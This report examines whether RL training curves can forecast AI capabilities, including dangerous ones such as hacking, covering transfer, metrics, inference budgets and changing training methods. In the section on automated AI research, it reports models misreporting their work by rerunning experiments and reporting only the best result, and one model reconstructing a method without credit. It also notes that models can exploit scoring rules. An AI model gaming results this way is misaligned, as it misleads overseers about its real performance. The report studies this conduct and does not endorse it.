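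Several changes could explain the higher scores. Newer models are built on new base models, and Meta alone reported a more than tenfold improvement in its pretraining efficiency. Newer models may also use more inference compute on a test, which would raise their scores even if RL had stopped improving the models. At the slope Ord measured for inference, 93 points would take about 1,250 times the inference compute. Developers have also added training tasks and improved their algorithms.

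The pattern of gains is weak evidence that RL mattered. Newsroom America reports that AI models are strongest in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They did worse on METR's less checkable tasks, where staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL on checkable tasks would produce such a gap, but so would a general focus on coding by developers, through better pretraining data and tools as well as RL.

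Developers now use AI to do research, which is another cause of recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this was speeding up work at one company. According to a summary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

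Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes this effect from AI becoming easier to improve, meaning that the same research effort brings larger gains. He argues that this second effect produced some of the faster progress, and gives RL as an example. The two effects are hard to tell apart in practice, because AI researchers can improve the RL algorithms themselves. A steady trend in ability could hide a falling return on RL compute that faster research has offset.

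A slowdown would have been just as ambiguous, because developers might have run short of suitable problems or models might have reached the top of the available tests. Scores on AIME, the source of Ord's slope, have little room left to improve, because o3 had already scored about 88% on one version and Microsoft AI reports 97.0% on the 2025 exam.

To isolate the effect of RL compute, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with the same recipe but several amounts of RL, then test them all with the same inference budget. The o1 training chart may come closest to this, but an outsider cannot tell without the numbers on its axis, the lengths of the answers and the details of the runs.

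## Does a smooth training curve predict ability on other tasks?

A developer's RL training curve, even when measured exactly, covers only the kind of task the model was trained on, whereas early warning usually concerns dangerous abilities outside the training set. To connect the two, a forecaster has to make two assumptions, either of which could be wrong: that a rising score on held-out validation problems brings higher scores on public benchmarks, and that those benchmarks track the dangerous ability.

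### From validation score to benchmark

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on held-out problems from the training collection because they doubted that benchmark scores suited the study of predictable scaling. In their runs, these validation scores and benchmark scores generally rose together. But runs with smaller batches stalled early on benchmarks while their validation scores were still improving, so predictions based on validation scores alone would have overestimated later benchmark gains.

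Larger batches avoided the problem. Longer solutions, fewer truncated solutions and larger models also seemed to help. Entropy, a common diagnostic that measures how varied a model's output is, followed nearly the same path with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, although the larger batch gave much better benchmark results.

A smaller experiment found that the run that does better in training can do worse on other tasks. *unix-ctf* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on automatically generated Unix command-line exercises twice, once directly and once after supervised fine-tuning. On held-out exercises, the original model solved 11.6%, the directly trained one 27.6% and the fine-tuned one 43.6%. Both trained models were then tested on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 "capture the flag" puzzles in which the player uses hacking skills to find hidden text. The run with the higher training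 reward did worse on these puzzles. Training also changed which puzzles the model solved more than it changed how many. The directly trained model solved six of the 15 forensics puzzles, up from one before training, a gain that barely showed in the overall score.

Validation scores can also rise because a model has learned to exploit the scoring rule, in which case it may have no new ability to transfer to other tasks.

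### Transfer and forgetting

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems and tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of these benchmarks, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
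| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests | Programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science | Scientific knowledge | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| WildGuardTest | Refusing harmful requests | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

This comparison does not isolate the effect of model family, because the Qwen model came straight from pretraining, while Google had already tuned the Gemma model to follow instructions. Gemma gained much less in mathematics, and some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Still, a forecaster with only the mathematics curves could not have predicted which model would improve at planning and which at using tools. Both models also became worse at refusing harmful requests, although the training data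 contained only mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues' theory of strategy choice offers an explanation. Training rewards the strategies that are valid for each problem. On a new problem, the model applies the preferences it learned from similar training problems. After very long training with almost no penalty for drifting, it keeps only the strategies with the most support from those problems, in their original proportions to one another.

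Suppose the original model would try strategy X on a new problem half the time, Y 30% of the time and Z 20% of the time, and that training eliminates Z and raises X and Y in proportion. The chance of picking a valid strategy then rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8) if only Y works on the new problem, but falls from 20% to zero if only Z works. Transfer therefore depends on the training data, the new task and the original model's habits. The theory cannot yet forecast a real case because nobody has a list of the strategies a large model might use or knows which of them a new task will require.

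In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training an agent in one environment lowered its scores in others more often than it raised them. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to act over many steps in one of four text-based environments (online shopping, household chores, a laboratory simulator and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle), then tested it in the other three. Training on shopping raised the success rate at shopping by 23.6 points but lowered success at household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%. When the model had first learned from demonstrations, its score fell in all 12 combinations of training environment and unfamiliar test environment.

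The size of the loss depended on the training environment, but not on how realistic it was. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved other abilities better than training on the household simulator. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments work better if they give the agent more information to sift through and require longer plans, but four environments are too few to establish a rule. They tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant text to the shopping environment. The trained model then scored 17.8% at household chores, up from 10.8% but still below its score before training.

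Earlier training also affected how much ability a model lost on other tasks. After Sokoban training, the shopping score fell by 56% in relative terms, but by only 11% if the model had first been fine-tuned on data that included shopping. That data did not include Sokoban, and the fine-tuning made the Sokoban score more vulnerable to such losses. Two models with similar curves on the training task can therefore lose different abilities.

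### Long coding tasks, hacking and biology

Larger models can show broad gains. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. Its score rose on all six outside benchmarks, including by 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which resembles the training tasks, and by 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where the model builds complete systems over several hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one, although no training task was nearly as long.

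The researchers work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks, and tested each benchmark with a single run. The five SWE-Marathon successes are also too few to measure the gain precisely. Still, the overall improvement across the benchmarks was statistically significant, even on those released after Surge AI collected the training data. The study compares only the start and end of one training run, so it shows that RL on short tasks can improve performance on long ones, but not that the training curve would have predicted the size of the improvement.

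Evidence on hacking is mixed. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares related models on capture-the-flag puzzles and finds that the effects of post-training aimed at coding ranged from substantial harm to clear improvement. It attributes the difference to whether the training examples teach the security reasoning that the puzzles require. Training directly on security tasks is more likely to help. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), RL on a mixture of security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks raised scores on two tests of reasoning about cyber threats by 5.8 and 9.7 points, with minor losses on some other benchmarks.

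A model can gain a dangerous ability without being trained for it directly. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes its ability to write working attacks as a "step-change" over earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in April 2026 and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. This evidence doesn't isolate the contribution of RL, but it means a developer can't rule out hacking ability just because the training tasks don't include hacking.

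In biology, *PertMind* (2026) reports wider transfer from a narrow reward. The researchers trained a model to predict how cells respond to interventions such as changing a gene. The model improved on types of cell it had not seen, and on related tasks such as choosing which experiments to prioritise. The researchers think RL made the model more likely to use helpful strategies it already had. These are ordinary research tasks, so the result doesn't show how RL affects the ability to cause harm.

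### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Even if skills transfer smoothly, success on a long task may not rise smoothly. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p⁵⁰, which is 8% when p is 0.95 and 61% when p is 0.99.

In the next table, the error rate per step halves each time compute quadruples. The numbers are illustrative.

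| Relative compute | Errors per step | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 5% | 8% |
| 64 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 256 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 0.625% | 73% |

The error rate follows a perfect power law throughout, but a tester who tries the whole task 100 times will probably see no successes at the first point and perhaps one at the second. The tester can see the trend in whole-task scores only once the model is already starting to succeed.

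The rise in success can look sudden or gradual, depending on how quickly steps become more reliable. The largest model that Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics problems made about 8% fewer errors with each doubling of compute. At that rate, going from 95% to 99% reliability would take about 19 doublings, so success would rise slowly.

The assumption that every error is fatal and independent also fails on real tasks. An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes has an effective reliability of 0.975 per step instead of 0.95, which raises its success rate on a 50-step task from 8% to 28%. If a task contains one step that the model can never do, greater reliability on the other steps won't help.

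Failed attempts can be near misses. Mehta and colleagues found that the original Kimi model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE, a benchmark in which models add new features to software, passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. A pass-or-fail score counts such an attempt the same as one that passed none. The original model solved 31.0% of the tasks, and RL raised this to 43.4%.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

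Researchers argued about such jumps before RL became a major part of training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises the debate. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric could create the apparent jump. In the 50-step example, the share of completed tasks jumps even though the share of correct steps rises only from 95% to 99%.

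Both descriptions can be true of the same model. For early warning, completing the whole task often matters most, because an attack that fails at its last step may do no damage. A smoother metric helps if the forecaster also knows how it translates into completed tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* concludes that forecasting benchmark scores remains difficult even with carefully chosen metrics.

One compromise is to score the stages of a task separately. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in *Feyospace-v1*, checks 16 signs of progress towards a working software attack and groups them into five tiers. The lowest tiers cover reaching and triggering the faulty code, and the highest is running any code the attacker chooses. The *Feyospace-v1* model reached the middle tier on two faults in a browser engine, which an all-or-nothing score would not have recorded as progress.

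Later research found limits that changing the metric does not remove. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that some scores fall before they rise, and that no single formula describes both parts of such a curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that simple power laws often predict accuracy when researchers control how they train the models, but frequently fail across models trained in different ways. A developer that changes its data and methods between generations is closer to the case where power laws frequently fail.

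### Forecasting from scores near zero

A method from November 2026 makes the test easier instead of changing the metric. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models part of the solution, so that even weak ones sometimes succeeded. They varied the amount of help in three ways: showing the beginning of a worked solution, showing a solution with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They then fitted one formula to every model and every level of help:

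accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is a minimum score, L and A set the bottom and top of the S-curve, and the β terms are fitted constants. More help has the same effect as a larger model, at a fixed exchange rate of β₂/β₁. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

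Forecasts with hints, based only on models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP of pretraining compute, came within three points of a 10²³ FLOP model's actual score of 25.9% on school mathematics problems. An ordinary scaling curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low. In another case, an ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by three points. Across the benchmarks and model families, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

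The first forecast has an extrapolation factor of 1,000, far larger than any in the RL tests on language models. But C represented pretraining compute or model size, so the method has not yet been shown to work on an RL run. It also needs careful measurement. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several training runs at most compute levels. With only one run at each level, the average error of forecasts made with a stronger model's help rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

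To test for a dangerous ability, testers would need a correct solution that they could reveal in parts, such as a record of a successful cyberattack. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of such a record and letting the model finish the task, but they did not test this on agents or safety evaluations. Testers cannot use this method for an attack that nobody has worked out yet.

### A recent rise from near zero

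ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, shows that a score near zero gives little warning of a large gain. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz.

Like the rise on FrontierMath, this one does not isolate the effect of RL. Switching to a setup adapted for OpenAI's models raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, to 100%, without any further training.

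### More inference than in training

Testing a model with too little inference compute can similarly hide its ability. A model trained on solutions of up to 100,000 tokens might stop improving when allowed to use more, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or beyond. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls the second case "compute extrapolation". He argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not do this, and that AI developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

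To exclude rare, unusually long training tasks, he defines N so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that each used less than N. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance still rises when it uses more than N on a test task. The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, which is different from the ceiling of an RL scaling curve. The "slope" is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend would predict. If a score had been rising by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and rises by only 5 beyond N, the slope is 0.5.

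Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model from the same RL run, with N equal to 100,000 tokens. The earlier version cannot use more than 100,000 tokens. The later version can, and it gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens (a slope of 1).

| Version | Score at 100,000 tokens | Score at 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 30% | 30% |
| Later in RL | 40% | 60% |

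A curve measured at 100,000 tokens shows a gain of 10 points, while the gain at 10 million tokens is 30 points. If 50% were the level of concern, the model would appear to be some way below it on the first curve, although it had already passed that level at the larger budget. The first curve could be smooth and its forecasts accurate, but those forecasts would apply only to the 100,000-token budget.

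The token limit may also cause a plateau. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum length of a solution from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. This shows that the ceiling of an RL curve depends on how long the model's solutions may be, though it isn't an example of compute extrapolation, because they changed the limit in training as well as in testing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that when extra compute brings no gain, the testing procedure may be the cause.

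The effect can be large in tests of hacking ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave models up to 50 million tokens per task, and sometimes more. About 8% of the short hacking problems in its suite required at least 10 million tokens to solve. On a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. AISI's estimate of the length of hacking task that leading models complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14 when the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. These figures show that a small fixed budget can make models look less capable and their progress look slower. They don't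 establish compute extrapolation in Tillman's sense, because outsiders don't know how many tokens the models used per task in training.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend in how much models gain per token, but the largest useful token budget is growing. This can be consistent with AISI's results if newer models improve at a similar rate but keep improving for longer. A test that was long enough for one generation may then be too short for the next.

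Extra inference does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual inference budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. Tillman likewise expects compute extrapolation to be easier in mathematics and hacking, where a model can detect partial progress.

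In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed reporting performance as a curve over inference compute and updating developers' safety frameworks to account for heavy use of that compute. An RL forecast would then involve testing each saved version of a model at several inference budgets and predicting how the whole curve will move. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens can make each test 20 times as expensive, so AISI is developing ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs.

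## What happens to the forecast when the training method changes?

The forecasts described so far assume that the training recipe stays the same as compute grows, but developers keep changing it. Some changes only bring a run to the same ceiling sooner, by making the saturating curve steeper (a higher B) or moving its halfway point to a lower compute (a lower Cmid). A forecast made before such a change still gives the right eventual score but too late a date. Other changes raise the ceiling A, so an earlier forecast may have ruled out an ability that the model later acquires.

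### Changing one part of the recipe

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of a basic recipe at a time, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. One of the largest effects came from reducing the numerical mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model. Both programs compute the model's final layer, which scores every possible next token. Using 32-bit precision for that layer in both programs, which keeps more digits, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 for the same model and problems.

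Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also changed the ceiling a lot. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model generated it. If a token in a correct solution has gone from 1% to 1.3%, the ratio is 1.3, and with an upper limit of 1.26 the token stops contributing to the update. CISPO caps the token's weight but lets it keep contributing. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole solution instead of one for each token. Both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. Raising DAPO's upper limit increased the ceiling up to a point, then reduced it. CISPO gave much the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

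Organising the chips differently mainly saved time. In the usual arrangement, the generators produce a large batch of solutions and the trainers make several updates from it, so the later updates use solutions from an outdated version of the model. PipelineRL passes solutions to the trainers as soon as a batch is ready and sends the updated model straight back to the generators, even if they are partway through a solution. The chips spend less time idle, and the model reaches a similar ceiling with much less compute.

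Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into the standard recipe from the earlier sections. When they reversed those choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most of the differences in ceiling disappeared.

| Change | Effect on the basic recipe | Effect within the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the final layer | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 | Ceiling within the noise; clearer benefit on the larger Scout model |
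| CISPO instead of DAPO | Much higher ceiling | Ceiling within the noise; B of 2.01 instead of 1.77 |
| PipelineRL | Much faster, slightly higher ceiling | Ceiling within the noise; faster |
| Leaving out problems whose attempts all score the same | Higher ceiling | Ceiling within the noise |
| Scaling rewards across the whole batch, not per problem | Little difference | Ceiling within the noise |

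The remaining effects were mostly on how quickly performance improves with compute. Going from half of the total improvement to 90% of it takes about 3.0 times the compute when B is 2.01 and about 3.5 times when B is 1.77.

One likely reason is that several of these choices fix the same weakness, so the recipe still works without any one of them. Khatri and colleagues found that 32-bit precision helps DAPO-style losses a great deal because it reduces numerical instability, to which CISPO is less sensitive. The short runs may also have exaggerated the effects, because the basic recipe's low ceiling may partly reflect approaching instability.

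Forecasters therefore can't class a change as affecting speed or the ceiling without knowing the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues list PipelineRL among the changes that mainly affect speed, but in an appendix they describe it as one of the few that shift the ceiling. A poor recipe is riskier to forecast from, because a small repair can raise its ceiling by nine points. A well-tuned recipe should bring fewer such surprises, but an outsider who sees only a plateau can't tell whether the recipe behind it was poor or well tuned.

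### Curves that cross

Using either larger batches or longer solutions raised even the full recipe's ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but both slowed early progress. A larger batch uses more attempts for each update, so the model gets fewer updates from the same compute. Longer solutions have a similar effect because each attempt takes more compute.

The next table shows the scores that the fitted curves give if the model starts at 0.20, a value chosen for illustration.

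| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Full recipe | With larger batches | With longer solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.489 | 0.268 | 0.255 |
| 8,000 | 0.569 | 0.365 | 0.353 |
| 16,000 | 0.598 | 0.492 | 0.494 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.614 | 0.620 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.638 |

On these curves, longer solutions overtake the full recipe at about 40,000 GPU-hours, and larger batches overtake it at about 45,000. The crossing point depends on the starting score. For larger batches, it is about 57,000 GPU-hours if the model starts from zero and about 30,000 if it starts from 0.40.

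A developer who compared raw scores after 4,000 GPU-hours would reject both changes. Fitting curves is supposed to prevent this mistake, but the curves are hard to fit to early data. After 4,000 hours, the full recipe has made about 70% of its total improvement and its curve has begun to flatten. The run with larger batches has a higher ceiling, but that ceiling is harder to estimate because the run has made only about 15% of its total improvement.

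### When a critic helps

*To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports another crossing, in a comparison of GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplified. Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate partway through an attempt how well the attempt will end. The comparison, done for the data company Scale AI, used more than 1,200 runs on simulated control tasks, mathematics with a three-billion-parameter model, and long command-line tasks with a four-billion-parameter model.

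In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 attempts, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 or more. On the command-line tasks, PPO led at a batch size of 128 and GRPO had caught up by 2,048, though the researchers ran each command-line configuration only once.

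Wei and colleagues attribute the crossing to the difference between noise and bias. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how to change the model. The critic reduces that noise but introduces bias, because its own estimates are systematically wrong. A larger batch averages out the noise, so the critic becomes less useful, but its bias remains. The versions of PPO that relied most on the critic lost their lead first.

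The batch size GRPO needed to match PPO also depended on the length of the task. In Pendulum, a balancing task, a batch of four was enough for GRPO to beat the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when an attempt lasted five actions, but GRPO needed a batch of 65,536 to catch up when an attempt lasted 200. A ranking of methods based on short tasks may therefore be wrong for the long tasks that matter more for dangerous abilities. These experiments used tiny networks on a simple task, but the results for language models suggest the same.

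### How many attempts per problem?

Even with one algorithm, a developer must decide how to divide the attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of attempts as

C = Bp · n · M

where Bp is the number of problems in each batch, n the number of attempts at each problem and M the number of updates. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test different divisions on three base models of four to eight billion parameters.

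With 32 problems per batch, runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many attempts started slowly and kept improving for longer. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget, but only up to a point. On easier problems it stopped rising at 512, even though the researchers tried up to 2,048, and on harder problems it levelled off sooner.

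On the easier problems, which a base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, more attempts helped mostly by making success more consistent. On the harder ones, which it solved at most about 6% of the time, they helped training find rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success, while a group of 512 has a 99% chance.

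Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem barely mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total batch fixed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues varied the number of attempts over a much wider range and let the batch grow with it. When they held the batch fixed, the best split of the batch between problems and attempts still shifted toward more attempts per problem as compute grew.

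The best score at each budget therefore comes from a different configuration. Someone who fits a curve to a pilot run with eight attempts per problem (n = 8) may forecast a plateau that the developer avoids by using 64 attempts. This change is at least partly predictable. Cheng, Xie and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the best n as a function of compute, and a developer could extend that curve to a larger budget. But the level at which the best n stops rising depended on the base model, the number of problems and their difficulty, so each new combination needs its own pilot runs.

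Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, approach the same choice theoretically, distinguishing the noise from sampling different problems and the noise among attempts at one problem. Wilhelm and Kao used a small grid of pilot runs to decide whether a setup needed relatively more updates or fewer. The grid identified the right region each time, but choosing a configuration this way did not improve the reward in later validation runs. The best division also depended on the test. Runs with the most updates often had the highest accuracy on final answers, while runs with fewer updates scored higher when a judge assessed the reasoning.

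### Measuring a change in compute

Researchers often express the value of a new method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's score. For the saturating curve, the compute needed to reach a score S is

C(S) = Cmid · ((S − R0)/(A − S))^(1/B)

and the gain is C(S) for the old method divided by C(S) for the new one. If the two methods differ only in Cmid, the gain is the same at every score. Halving Cmid, for example, always gives a gain of 2.

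When the ceilings differ, the compute-equivalent gain depends on the score at which it is measured. On the illustrative curves above, the gain from larger batches is about 0.26 at a score of 0.50 and 0.44 at 0.60. Both values are below 1, so larger batches need more compute to reach those scores. The gain rises to 1.3 at 0.609 and is infinite from 0.610 upwards, because the full recipe with its original batch size never reaches those scores.

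Epoch AI used the measure in 2025 to estimate the gain from reasoning training, the combination of RL and long chains of thought that OpenAI introduced with o1. It fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, o1 performed like a version of GPT-4o with about nine times the compute. Estimates for several OpenAI and Anthropic models on three science and mathematics tests centred on about ten times the compute, but those for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times.

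With its extended thinking switched on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to these longer answers and half to training, but it had to guess which base models some of the reasoning models came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing.

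### Why the old curve could not show the break

Reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. On a logarithmic axis, a 20% increase is less than a tenth of the distance covered by a ninefold increase. A forecaster who extended GPT-4o's curve to o1's training compute would have predicted almost no change.

A better formula would not have helped, because the old curve was fitted to models that had been pretrained but had no reasoning training, so the data held no information about what that training would do. Small pilot runs might have missed it too. Epoch AI's review of the evidence on such innovations, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. OpenAI could fit a new curve once it had its first few results, as its o1 chart shows,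 but by then the old trend had already broken.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this break in the record of model releases. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, hiding the later models each time to test how well the curve predicted them. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

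In several cases, smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well as a pair of lines, so the record does not prove a sudden jump. Developers also increased inference compute during the same months. A pair of lines is useful for forecasting only after reasoning models have appeared, because before then there is no data to fit the second line.

Training methods may change again. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a method in which the model writes its own solutions, as in RL, but receives a score for every step instead of one for the result. The company calls the method cheap and powerful. A curve fitted to runs that reward only final answers can't predict how much a model would gain from being scored on every step.

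### Can the rate of change be forecast?

Even if single breakthroughs are unpredictable, their average rate might be steady. Researchers usually measure this rate as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates this factor at about 9 for models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, with estimates ranging from 3 to 40.

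Very little of this evidence concerns post-training. Epoch AI's review of the published estimates found that none fully captures it, because developers disclose too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend. The review lists one annual figure for post-training alone, a threefold improvement. It comes from Anthropic's safety policy, and Anthropic calls the estimate informal and does not explain it. The review's rough guess is that all methods and data together bring a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 would take more than three years to accumulate at twofold a year and about seven months at fiftyfold.

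Improvements also arrive unevenly, which an average doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 72% of the gains in pretraining, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers. Most of the rest came from the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Long periods of small refinements separated these steps. If post-training develops in the same way, even a correct ten-year average would not indicate whether the next large step will come this year or in five years.

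The Transformer's advantage also grew with compute, from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some measured progress may therefore come from applying an old discovery at a larger scale rather than from new discoveries. Such progress would be easier to forecast, but only for innovations that already exist. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the size of modern training runs, and did not cover post-training.

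### Can AI invent the next method?

Any estimate based on past progress assumes that people will keep finding new methods at about the same rate. That rate could change if AI systems took over the search. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether they can. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently to be in either model's training data.

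Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but also slowed training. At equal running time, and without the gains from repeated runs, it achieved 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs and reporting the best one. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean without any real progress. The models' reasoning showed that they understood this. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

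Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO without acknowledging it. Knowing the idea was therefore not enough to carry it out well. However, this was only one task, and it compared the models with a successful human paper rather than a typical week of human research.

Automated research looks more successful when it only has to beat a basic recipe, which is easier than matching a new invention. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search proposed ideas, ran them and built on the best. Within ten rounds it found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a GRPO baseline. However, the results of Khatri and colleagues show that a basic recipe can leave a lot of room for improvement. The language models in the search often generated useful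 ideas, but the ideas tended to stop improving early. Training the idea-generating model with RL raised the average quality of its ideas but did not improve the best ones, because the model converged on simple ideas.

Agents are improving at the more routine work of post-training another model. *ImportAI 449* reports that scores on PostTrainBench, a test of this skill, rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 within roughly six months.

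Automated search may still miss the changes that matter most for a forecast. Each model in Epoch AI's test had less compute for its whole project than Khatri and colleagues used for one short comparison run, though the two studies used different models and tasks. Choosing methods by their results in short runs favours those that are ahead early. It would probably have ruled out larger batches, whose benefit appeared only after tens of thousands of GPU-hours.

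## What happens when rewards and environments change?

A published RL curve shows progress on one set of tasks under one scoring rule. New tasks can restart progress that had stalled, and a new scoring rule can change what a given score means. Developers change the tasks and the scoring rule between model generations, and sometimes during a run.

### How a supply of harder tasks keeps a curve rising

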